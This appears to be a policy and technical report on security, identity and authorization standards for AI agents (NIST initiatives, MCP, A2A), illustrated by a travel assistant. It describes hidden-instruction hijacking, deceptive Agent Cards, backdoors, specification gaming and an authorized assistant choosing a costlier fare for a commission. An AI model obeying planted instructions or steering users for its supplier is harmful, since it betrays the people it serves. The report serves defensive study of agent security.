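*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), by an Anthropic employee, may be the most useful addition for the traveller. It adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform gives every agent a permanent identifier that it never reassigns, and signs a statement that the agent exchanges for an access token. The platform has a separate signing authority for each customer. An airline has to establish trust with that authority only once, by looking up its published keys, and can then deal with any of that customer's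 agents. This saves the most work when the customer is a company with many agents. The permanent identifier would help the traveller in a dispute, because the platform couldn't have reassigned an old identifier in the airline's log to another customer's assistant.

### An authorised assistant that chooses badly

Suppose the assistant's supplier earns a commission on more expensive fares. Two seats would get the traveller home on Friday, one for $120 and one for $190, and the assistant buys the $190 seat. The assistant has a valid credential, runs unaltered software and acts within the permission she gave. If the airline asks her to confirm the $190 fare, she may well say yes, because nobody has told her about the cheaper seat.

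No check in the WIMSE draft would stop this purchase, and the other proposals also concern who an agent is and what authority it has. Monitoring systems SHOULD look for misuse such as stolen tokens, excessive privileges and unexpected sequences of actions, but an airline would expect one seat purchase after a cancelled flight. Compliance checks compare the agent's behaviour with a policy the companies write, and that policy may not prohibit commissions.

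An identity standard can't reasonably be expected to determine whether a fare is too high, but it could make that easier for others to judge. The required log records that the assistant bought a seat for the traveller and that the airline allowed it. To find out whether she overpaid, the traveller would also need to know which seats the airline offered the assistant that day, and the draft doesn't require either company to keep that list.

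## NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on the security of AI agents, listing among the risks an agent that pursues the wrong objective although nobody has tampered with it. The IETF's drafts do not cover this kind of failure, in which an assistant stays within its permissions but still chooses badly. In February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which consists of research, consultation and voluntary guidance. A planned project on agent identity will at first exclude agents from outside a company, such as the traveller's assistant when it contacts the airline.

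### Three pillars

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the initiative on 17 February. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as the US government's main point of contact for companies that want testing and joint research on commercial AI.

The initiative has three pillars, set out in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. A second page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the work under each:

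- Industry-led standards, and US leadership in international standards bodies. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines.
- Open-source protocols that their own communities develop and maintain. NIST looks for barriers that keep protocols from working together, and the National Science Foundation funds the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.
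- Research on agent security and identity. NIST studies how agents can prove who they are, and develops security tests.

The announcement presents security largely as a condition for adoption, because people won't use agents they don't trust. The initiative is also meant to help with "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". CAISI also focused on adoption in the listening sessions it planned from April. It wanted to learn what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI and use the answers to choose practical projects. People had until 20 March to register interest.

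### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

The laws NIST cites as authority for its January request allow it to do measurement research, develop best practices and help industry improve its products. None of these powers would let NIST require an airline to ask for confirmation before selling a $900 seat.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the public comments for the Technology Policy Institute, argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect other institutions to give a NIST standard force in three ways:

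- A court that hears a negligence case may use it as the benchmark for reasonable care.
- Federal agencies may write it into their purchasing requirements.
- Insurers may make it a condition of cover.

Suppose NIST published a guide recommending that agents get the user's confirmation before any purchase above a set amount. The airline could ignore it, but if the traveller sued over the $900 fare, her lawyer could cite the guide as evidence of what a careful company does. A government department that buys flights could also require the confirmation step in its contract, and the airline might then keep the step for all its customers to avoid running two versions. These effects are uncertain, since a judge may decide that a guide written for another setting has little relevance, and insurers can't easily price a risk with a short history.

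### The request for information on agent security

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) contains CAISI's questions to the public. It was published on 8 January, with comments due by 9 March. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which would include buying a ticket. It excludes ordinary chatbots and the use of agents for cyberattacks.

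NIST focused on risks from the AI model inside the agent. Attackers may manipulate the model through the data it reads or learns from, for example with an instruction hidden in a fare description. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the model. An uncompromised model may also do harm, for instance through "specification gaming", in which it meets a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose.

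This last risk makes NIST's scope wider than that of A2A or the agentproto charter. But NIST asked only about misbehaving models that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An assistant that buys a $190 seat when a $120 one was available doesn't obviously threaten any of these.

The questions fall under five headings: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on the environment in which it works, and what government and researchers should do. Some are close to the traveller's worries, such as how mature human approvals for consequential actions are and how far anyone can undo what an agent has done. NIST also asked about the risks when agents deal with other agents.

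NIST marked nine questions as priorities for people with little time. These don't include the questions about multi-agent systems or an agent's dealings with other parties, which are the closest to a case where an assistant negotiates with an airline's agent. The request doesn't mention A2A or MCP. It refers only to NIST's own documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, guidance on secure software development, and SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general.

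NIST has since published an analysis of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. They also thought that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. The roles they saw for government included providing implementation guidance, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards, none of which would compel a company to act. CAISI had said in its request notice that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and its own tests of agents (NIST, 2026).

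### The identity concept paper

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products to show companies how to apply security standards. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), it asked whether it should do this for agents, and it took comments from 5 February to 2 April.

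They name the standards they are thinking of using:

- MCP.
- OAuth 2.0 and its draft successor 2.1, with OpenID Connect.
- SPIFFE, which the IETF draft also allows.
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across many systems.
- Next Generation Access Control, which stores access rules as a graph and can change them when something happens.

A2A is not on the list, but the list is open to suggestions. SCIM could help fill one gap in the IETF draft, which lacks rules for retiring an agent. A company that dropped an assistant could use SCIM to remove the assistant's identity from every connected system.

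Across the concept paper and the January request, NIST asks questions about all six kinds of safety requirement but proposes no answers.

| Safety matter | What NIST asked |
|---|---|
| Authentication | What counts as strong authentication for an agent? |
| Authorization and delegation | How can a company limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do? |
| User approval | How can an agent's identity be tied to that of the person who approves its actions? |
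| Revocation | How should companies issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? |
| Audit | How can agents log their actions and intent so that tampering shows? |
| Agent behaviour | Which controls prevent hidden instructions from taking effect, or limit the damage when they do? |

The project would begin inside companies. Booth and colleagues suggest using agents to analyse security data, to write and deploy software, and to help staff with everyday work such as managing calendars. They exclude "external agents from untrusted sources" from the first stage because a company has more control over its own agents and can see more of what they do. Later stages could include agents that belong to individuals.

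That order makes sense for a laboratory demonstration, but it postpones the harder problem of external agents. The traveller's assistant is external to the airline, which has no particular reason to trust the assistant's supplier. Both the WIMSE draft and NIST's project are therefore most useful where one organisation runs everything.

The main product would be a practice guide describing a working example and the lessons from building it. The plan is also to share those lessons with the bodies that write the standards. This could matter more than the guide, since a team that has tried to revoke an agent's access across five products will know which specification made it difficult.

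The NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November. The listing still describes the project as planned. The NCCoE has posted a summary of the comments on an online hub and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", but the project is the same.

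### What NIST advises so far

NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, which Fisher and Galluzzo based partly on the comments, is the clearest sign of where the guidance is heading. It describes bad habits that security specialists have fought for decades and that agents are bringing back.

People share their passwords with agents, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent took an action. Developers give agents long-lived API keys and often leave the keys unprotected in files and logs. Agents that run on a laptop get all of the laptop owner's access. The post recommends giving agents separate identities, with short-lived tokens that grant limited access.

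They also warn of prompt fatigue, and compare it to an attack in which someone floods a phone with login requests until its owner accepts one. They add that a tool can misuse MCP's feature for asking the user questions by requesting a password, against MCP's own guidance. They mention a possible remedy, an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees to a whole course of action in advance. For the traveller, that might be one approval for a Friday morning flight and a hotel, with a price limit on each.

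Fisher and Galluzzo concede that consumer agents are harder. An airline has little or no control over the identity of an assistant someone else supplies, and if a traveller has shared her password with it, the airline may not be able to tell the assistant from the traveller. They conclude that for consumers the secure way has to be the easy way. A reader from Atsign, which makes identity software, went further in a reply to the post. The reader wrote that people adopt these habits because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, and "You do not fix that with guidance." Atsign has a product to promote, but the argument fits Fisher and Galluzzo's account of why people share passwords.

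### Control overlays

Since 2025, NIST has been working on overlays for AI systems, including agents, based on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of the controls that matter for one type of system, with guidance on how to apply them. SP 800-53 already includes a control that limits each user and program to the access it needs. An overlay for agents might add that a travel assistant's token should cover one booking and expire when the trip is over.

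The most common position among the comments that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations preferred agent-specific overlays or profiles to a new framework. With this approach, companies that already follow the catalogue would have less to learn.

Overlays may also be the shortest route to a binding rule. Federal agencies already have to draw on SP 800-53 to protect their own systems, so contracts could apply an agent overlay to their suppliers without a new law. However, the catalogue was written for organisations with security staff. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that small developers could be shut out if it assumes everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

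### What commenters wanted, and where they split on mandatory rules

Wallsten and Oh Lam count "over 80 substantive comments" on the January request, and their review lists about 70 of the filers. The docket numbers in the list go up to 532, which suggests that several hundred people and organisations commented. The list leaves out at least one well-known group, the Future of Life Institute. Most of the filers listed are companies or trade associations, with one regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and no consumer organisation. The positions below come mostly from this review and from Anthropic's full submission.

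Filers broadly agreed on the technical problems. They named hidden instructions as a threat most often, and Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one layer of ordinary code outside the model that can block an action regardless of the model's output. AP2 applies the same principle by keeping language models away from its consent screen. Many filers wanted agents to have their own identities, with narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed.

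Trade associations for software, telecoms and consumer electronics asked for guidance that is voluntary and doesn't prescribe particular designs. Anthropic (2026) made the fullest argument for this, saying that developers are still trying out many kinds of agent and that a mandated design could fix one pattern in place before anyone knows which is most secure. It applied this argument particularly to multi-agent systems, and thought it was too early even to state best practices for them.

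Anthropic objects to mandated designs but doesn't rule out regulation. It suggested that government could, where appropriate, build "measurement expectations" into regulatory frameworks. Such a rule might require the assistant's supplier to report how often hidden instructions succeed against the assistant, but let the supplier choose the defences.

The Box Commons, a little-known group, proposed a much stricter requirement in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It argued that an agent should need a behavioural safety certificate before anyone authorizes it to act in sensitive contexts. Such a certificate might catch an assistant that steers its users to expensive fares for a commission, which no identity check would. But a certifier would need an agreed test of good behaviour, and Anthropic complains that the field lacks agreed measures even for security.

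The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told NIST that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once deeper security and trustworthiness problems had been dealt with. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, called agent security a "nascent" field and saw that as a reason for rigorous guidance. Anthropic cited the field's immaturity as a reason not to prescribe designs. The two positions are compatible, since guidance can be rigorous about testing without prescribing designs.

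Commenters also disagreed about agent identity. Okta, GoDaddy and others promoted approaches close to what they sell. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that whichever design NIST favours will become the default, so even a voluntary standard can give one vendor a lasting advantage. Anthropic worried that companies between agents and websites would use identification to block agents or charge them for access, which would give honest developers a reason to hide what their agents are. The traveller would be worse off whether her assistant was shut out or the airline did not know what it was dealing with.

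One request concerned the federal definition of a security incident, which refers to acts "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that this definition doesn't fit a properly authorized agent that causes harm. Anthropic's examples include an agent that isn't allowed to open the personnel system but works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. The usual incident forms have no place for this because nobody broke in and nothing malfunctioned. The same would be true of an assistant that used valid permission to buy the more expensive seat. Without a shared term for such failures, companies can't easily count them, and an incident-reporting rule would probably not cover them.

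### Measuring how easily an agent can be hijacked

CAISI's tests of agent hijacking provide the initiative's measurements. In each test, an evaluator gives the agent an ordinary job in a simulated setting and hides an instruction in the material it has to read. The evaluator then measures the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the hidden instruction. For the travel assistant, the job might be to compare fares and the hidden instruction to forward the traveller's passport number. An evaluator can also check whether the agent finished the original job, since a useless agent could avoid hijacking by refusing everything.

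The January request cites CAISI research from a year earlier to demonstrate the risk. Anthropic also reports that CAISI has tested several versions of Claude before release under a voluntary agreement, and has attacked its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic says this "materially improved" its products. The company benefits from a good relationship with the agency, but it had little need to volunteer this opinion.

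The result of a security test depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that adapt to the defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist a determined attacker. Several filers concluded that a model's refusal should not count as a security control.

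The second limitation Anthropic raised is that most existing tests examine the model alone. The harm from a successful attack depends on the software around the model. If the travel assistant can send messages only to the airline, an instruction to send a passport number to a stranger fails even when the model follows it. A useful test would reproduce the permissions and tools of a real deployment, but people currently have to build each such test by hand, so few do, and the results are hard to compare.

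Reliability matters even when no one is attacking an agent. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. If an airline's AI agent handled 50,000 rebookings a month, it would get about 50 of them wrong at 99.9% reliability and about one wrong every two months at 99.999%.

NIST wants its evaluations to inform both protocol design and "consumer comparison". If it published comparable scores, the traveller could choose an assistant partly on how well it resists hidden instructions. Conformity to A2A or MCP doesn't give her this information, because it doesn't measure how easily a model can be fooled.

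### Whether the guidance comes too late

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, the same month the comment period on agent security closed. Eight months later, the NCCoE's identity project was still being planned, while MCP had since removed sessions and revised its login rules. By the time a practice guide appears, much software will depend on choices that NIST had no part in.

Anthropic cites this gap in speed as an argument for industry bodies, saying that MCP spread and moved to a neutral foundation at "a pace no formal standards process could match". Anthropic has a vote in the AAIF, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it also proposed addressing the gap by giving CAISI observer or advisory roles in these bodies while the standards are still being written. NIST has been a non-voting Associate of the AAIF since October, so it can now object to a draft before it is final, although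 the members are free to disregard the objection.

The protocols are also less settled than the objection implies. MCP's next revision is due in March 2027, and each revision so far has tightened the rules for developers who use authorization. Many of the weaknesses exist because features already in the protocols are optional. A guide could tell companies to buy only MCP servers that require a login, or A2A agents that sign their cards and keep an audit trail. A customer who put these requirements in a contract would turn a SHOULD or a MAY into an obligation for that supplier without changing the protocol.

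Guidance can't help where the protocol lacks the necessary feature. A2A has no message for withdrawing an assistant's authority, and AP2 has none for telling an airline that a customer has cancelled a mandate. A company can agree on private messages with its regular partners, but other companies' agents won't be able to process them. Delay does the most harm here, because the maintainers would have to add the message and everyone who had already built on the protocol would have to update.

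Relying on contracts to enforce NIST's advice also favours large buyers. A bank can refuse to deal with a supplier that keeps no audit trail, but the traveller with a cancelled flight accepts whatever terms the airline offers. She would benefit only if a court, an insurer or a bigger customer had already persuaded the airline to follow the advice.

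## What implementers do with the requirements

In a 2026 study, four in ten of the remote MCP servers that researchers found on the public internet offered their tools without a login. The specification allows this because authorization is optional in MCP. But a stricter rule might not have changed the figure much. In the closest thing to a direct test, MCP's official software kits left out absolute requirements (MUST) about as often as recommendations (SHOULD), and omission rates varied far more between kits than between the two kinds of requirement.

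### Two counts of MCP servers

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reported that 53% of open-source MCP servers relied on static keys, which stay valid until somebody replaces them, and that 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells short-lived credentials for agents and released a free key-handling tool with the study.

The method was quick and rather rough. Skverer searched GitHub for signs of an MCP server, favoured repositories with many stars, and downloaded the README file (the developers' own introduction) from 5,205 of them. A language model then read each README and classified the credentials it mentioned. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the actual number of servers is probably closer to 3,700 than to the reported "over 5,200". The model couldn't tell what kind of credential 26.4% of the servers used. Among those it could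 classify, about 14% used OAuth.

The credentials Skverer counted are keys that a server uses to access the service behind it, such as the key that lets a calendar server on the traveller's laptop read her online calendar. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that not every such service accepts OAuth, so developers sometimes have to use a key. In 79% of the servers that used API keys, the key arrived through an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. This is the method MCP specifies for local servers. These keys are a real risk, but many of the developers who rely on them aren't breaking any MCP rule.

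In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how servers check the clients that call them, which is closer to the airline's problem. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 by hand and found one mistake.

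Of the servers, 3,233 (40.6%) had no authentication, 2,428 (30.5%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.0%) used static tokens or keys. The two studies examined different points of access, so the difference between 8.5% and 30.5% doesn't show that OAuth is spreading.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could access more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

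The search engines list only publicly reachable servers, so the count misses those on private company networks. The Vibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned* reports almost the same share from a smaller scan, with no authentication on 214 of 518 servers (41%), but it is an anonymous post and weak evidence by itself. It also describes servers that show their list of tools to anyone but require credentials to call one. Some of the 3,233 open servers may work this way, in which case the count overstates how many let anyone call their tools.

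### Developers who chose OAuth

MCP's strict rules apply only when a developer chooses to support authorization, so servers with OAuth are a better test of whether written rules work. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of these servers and found at least one flaw in each, for a total of 325.

| What the login server should do | Servers that failed, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Limit the addresses to which a newly registered program can direct login codes | 114 |
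| Insist on PKCE, which makes a stolen login code useless | 81 |
| Show the user where the login code will go | 72 |
| Send codes only to the address the program registered | 28 |
| Refuse a login code that somebody has already used | 6 |

According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP only recommends the first two, and they want the project to make both mandatory. Hardt's OAuth framework makes the last two absolute requirements, and far fewer servers broke those, so the wording appears to affect compliance.

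But another explanation is that developers usually take their login server from existing software, which probably rejects used codes automatically. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the same software also contributes to the most common flaw, because it has built-in automatic registration that developers turn on without adding restrictions.

The 119 servers are also under 5% of those with OAuth, and they aren't a random sample. The tests needed servers that accept automatic registration, so flaws in automatic registration were likely to be common among them. The study had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may well be safer. It also predates MCP's July 2026 revision, which deprecated automatic registration.

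### 310 Agent Cards from 36 million domains

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent survey of A2A. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) came closest in *We Have All the Cards*. They requested Agent Cards from 36.1 million internet domains and got 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. They don't report how many of the agents required credentials or how many of the cards were signed, so it remains unknown how often companies use A2A's optional signature.

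A2A may be more widely used than the small number suggests, because a company whose agents talk only to each other or to a few partners has no reason to publish a card on its public website. The count also excluded any card that lacked one of the eight fields version 1.0 requires, which probably left out some agents that still run the older version.

Two people read all 310 cards and labelled them independently, agreeing on 300. After discussion, they judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies, and its description included a message to other agents that it "should be the top recommendation". A signature would have proved only that the agent's owner wrote the description.

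### Whether software kits follow a MUST more often

Few developers need to implement a protocol from its specification, because they can use a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that sends and reads the protocol's messages. If the SDK doesn't implement a rule, software built with it will often not follow that rule either.

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) checked MCP's ten official software development kits (SDKs), each for a different programming language, against 275 clauses of the June 2025 specification. They converted each SDK into a common form that lists its actions and the conditions that trigger them, then used a language model to judge from the relevant code whether the SDK met each clause. They counted 59 clauses as unconditional MUSTs and treated the other 216, including every conditional MUST, as optional.

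The study found 1,270 gaps, most of them in optional clauses, and concluded that developers tend to follow the mandatory clauses and skip the optional ones. But most of the specification is optional, and the difference disappears after adjusting for the number of clauses of each kind.

| | Unconditional MUST | All other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 59 | 216 |
| Checks across ten kits | 590 | 2,160 |
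| Judged missing | 275 | 995 |
| Share missing | 47% | 46% |

These shares come from adding up the study's results for each kit. Those results contain a few inconsistencies, but none large enough to change the overall findings.

The choice of kit made a much bigger difference than whether a clause was mandatory. The Go kit lacked 31% of the mandatory clauses and 29% of the others, while the PHP kit lacked 71% and 78%.

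The wording of a clause may still matter. Three experts reviewed 400 of the verdicts and found about one in seven wrong, and the study doesn't report whether errors were more common for mandatory clauses. Many of the 275 clauses have little to do with safety, and some may be for the application to implement rather than the kit. Still, if developers took MUST much more seriously than SHOULD, the 2,750 checks ought to show some sign of it.

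The study's claims about danger are weaker. A second automated step was meant to separate exploitable gaps from harmless ones, but it labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 exploitable, so it filtered out almost none. The maintainers' reaction is better evidence. Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports; the maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five high priority.

### Faults in the specification

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in A2A 1.0 that remain even when everyone follows every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. They used a language model, with human checks, to break the specification into 929 statements. From these they built a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 possible moves between them. They then searched the map for permitted moves that would defeat one of the specification's own security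 goals.

Eleven weaknesses remained. One concerns the context ID, which A2A uses to group related messages. The specification doesn't define who owns a context, so one customer's assistant might be able to add messages to another customer's conversation. Another concerns the skills listed on an Agent Card, which the agent declares itself and the protocol doesn't test. A dishonest agent can therefore advertise a skill it lacks and collect the confidential details that come with each task.

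Changing SHOULD to MUST would not fix any of this, because the text doesn't include the necessary rule at any requirement level. A2A's steering committee has replied to the two most serious reports and is working with the researchers on them.

Lotfi and colleagues analysed only the specification, so a real agent may be safer than the text requires. A2A requires an authorization check on every operation, and a careful developer who applied this to contexts would probably close the first gap. The search had a precision of 73.3%, which implies that expert reviewers rejected about four of 15 candidate weaknesses as false alarms.

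### Faults in the code

Sometimes the rule is adequate but the software breaks it. MCP forbids a client from sending a server any token that wasn't issued by that server's login server. Yang and colleagues found that the Python kit for MCP checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not who had issued it. A token for an airline's server could therefore have been sent to someone else's. The maintainers gave the report top priority. Such faults are the easiest to deal with, because a test can detect them and one correction to the kit reaches every program that installs the update.

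Another of their examples is less convincing. MCP recommends that a server notify its clients when its tools change. The TypeScript kit does this automatically and the Python kit didn't, which Yang and colleagues say could let a malicious server alter a tool's description unnoticed. But the operator of a malicious server can suppress the notice whatever the kit does, so the notification isn't a reliable defence, though it helps honest servers keep their clients up to date.

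### Faults in the model

A message format cannot prevent a correctly formatted message from deceiving a language model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues generated 260 deceptive Agent Cards, all valid under A2A's format, and asked nine models to judge them with the same instructions. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 92.3%, while the weakest, Mistral Nemo, caught 25.8%. Two assistants could therefore both comply fully with A2A and still differ greatly in how easily a card deceives them. An important limit of the test is that the models were told to look for deception, whereas an assistant in use would be occupied with another task, such as rebooking a flight.

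Catching more bad cards can also mean rejecting more good ones. On the 310 real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 that the human readers distrusted, but also 46% of the harmless ones. An assistant that rejected nearly half of all honest airlines would be of little use to a traveller. GPT-5.5 struck a better balance, flagging 25 of the 28 distrusted cards and 14 harmless ones.

Researchers have to hold the model constant to find out how much the protocol itself contributes. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) uses matched pairs of tasks with the same model, tools and arrangement of agents, so that only the contents of the protocol's messages differ. It also describes two earlier benchmarks. ProtocolBench fixes the model, prompts and hardware and compares protocols on usefulness, overhead, recovery from failure and security features. AIP-Bench examines commercial agent platforms, and its designers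 demonstrated a multi-stage attack that hijacked a payment. MCP-SafetyBench covers 20 types of attack on MCP servers, hosts and users, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

There is much more evidence about attacks and failures than about defences. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent research, identified 44 security evaluations. Forty-two tested an attack or a failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence.

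### Conformance tests and the price of failing them

The MCP project released conformance tests for its official software development kits (SDKs) in January 2026 and planned to publish a three-tier ranking of the SDKs the following month. According to the project's *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs*, a Tier 1 SDK must pass every required test and a Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of them. Tier 3 is for experimental or partial SDKs.

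To reach Tier 1, the top tier, a kit must include capabilities that the specification makes optional, such as letting a server ask the user a question. Model Context Protocol exempts only extensions and experimental features. In Schiller's terms, this turns a MAY into a "MUST implement" for anyone seeking Tier 1, though applications still don't have to use the feature.

The suite's safety tests include login scenarios, listed in a copy of its documentation on Socket, in which a client has to find a login server's details and register with it. These check that an honest login succeeds. Most of the flaws Zhou and colleagues found were logins that succeeded when they should have failed, which a suite has to test for separately. Another copy of the documentation, pkgstats' *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, warns that the suite is unfinished and unstable.

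A software development kit (SDK) that fails gets a lower tier, but developers can still use it. The score is the percentage of tests passed, so a Tier 2 SDK could presumably fail several login tests and stay in Tier 2. The original proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs Tiering System*, also gives Tier 1 maintainers seven days to address a security problem, a deadline that may protect people more than the score does.

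A2A has an official test kit too. It sends requests to a running agent and groups its tests under mandatory rules, capabilities, quality and features, according to the documentation of one language kit, GitHub's *a2a elixir*. Its report places the agent on one of four levels, from non-compliant to full-featured. Ecosyste.ms' *a2a-compliance*, which describes a rival tool, claims that the official kit has no security probes, while the rival checks encryption and whether an agent asks for credentials, among other things. That comparison comes from a competitor, although the competitor also recommends the official kit to SDK developers. An airline's agent can still publish a card and sell tickets after a bad report.

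Other tests check compatibility. A2A's integration kit, described in Ecosyste.ms' *ITK* (2026), passes an instruction along a chain of agents to see whether SDKs in different languages and versions work together. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes a foundation group's plan to run similar tests of MCP's authorization features and demonstrate successful ones at a conference run by the research firm Gartner. Such tests matter for safety because companies tend to switch off a login that doesn't work with their partners' products, but passing them doesn't show that a product would refuse an impostor.

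### Defaults, registries and badges

Developers in a hurry copy sample code, and its security practices spread. Skverer recalls that almost all of the first sample servers for MCP used keys with broad access that never expired. The official examples were later corrected, but thousands of developers had already followed the pattern.

Kits also differ in what they leave to the developer. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A 1.0 explains that in Python, developers add A2A's addresses to their own web application and keep their own middleware, the code that handles each request first. Middleware commonly includes login checks, so an airline with a well-protected web application can extend that protection to its agent with little work. A beginner with no login code may publish an agent that breaks A2A's mandatory rule on authentication. Nothing warns the developer of the omission, and they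 may not learn of it until somebody exploits it.

Registries, which list servers for others to find, could put more pressure on implementers, because a server loses users if a registry refuses or removes it. A listing is now only weak evidence that a server is safe. The Vibeish drew its 518 servers partly from MCP's official registry, but it doesn't report results for those servers separately. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 67,057 registry entries that found a substantial portion were at risk of hijacking, and another that found poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Testing servers' logins before listing them would catch neither problem.

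Another risk is that people read too much into badges. Model Context Protocol's tiering proposal would let a kit display its score, for example "90% MCP Compliant", and the rival A2A tool also produces badges. The maintainers or operators run these tests themselves, whereas a certification mark in the stricter sense would need an independent tester and an owner who could withdraw the mark. The traveller might reasonably take "90% compliant" for a statement about safety, but the unmet 10% could include the check on who issued a token.

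### How many chains are authenticated from end to end

Suppose the traveller's request passes through three agents after it leaves her assistant: the airline's, a booking platform's and a hotel's. If a share *p* of all agents authenticate their callers, and each does so independently of the others, all three will authenticate their callers in a share *p*³ of chains.

No measured value is available for A2A, so this estimate uses the MCP figure from Zhou and colleagues, who found some form of authentication on 59.45% of servers. At that rate, about one in five three-step chains would be authenticated at every step (0.5945³ ≈ 0.21).

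| Share of agents that authenticate callers | Chains of three fully authenticated | Chains of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the share with OAuth) | 3% | 0.3% |
| 59% (the share with any authentication) | 21% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

For 90% of three-agent chains to be fully authenticated, about 96.5% of agents would have to check their callers. A rule that most developers follow is therefore far from adequate for long chains.

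The 21% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. If every chain stayed inside one company, and each company protected either all of its agents or none, the share of three-agent chains with every agent protected would be 59%. If the unprotected agents were spread so that every chain contained one, it would be zero. The share for real ticket-buying chains is probably higher than 21%, because A2A makes authentication mandatory and a business that takes payments has more to lose than the owner of a demonstration server. The survey also gives busy and abandoned servers equal weight.

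Golan Yosef of Pynt, an API security firm, assessed more than 280 MCP servers and put the risk at 9% for a system with one server and 92% for a system with ten, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*. If each server carried an independent 9% risk, the combined risk for ten would be only 61%. The likeliest reason for the difference is that servers that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, for instance when one brings in text from a stranger and another can spend money.

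A fully authenticated chain also protects the traveller less than it seems to, because each agent checks only its immediate caller and A2A messages don't identify the user. Lotfi and colleagues rate this loss of identity as one of their two most serious findings. A dishonest agent in the middle could collect credentials that pass through it, and neither the hotel nor the login server could detect this.
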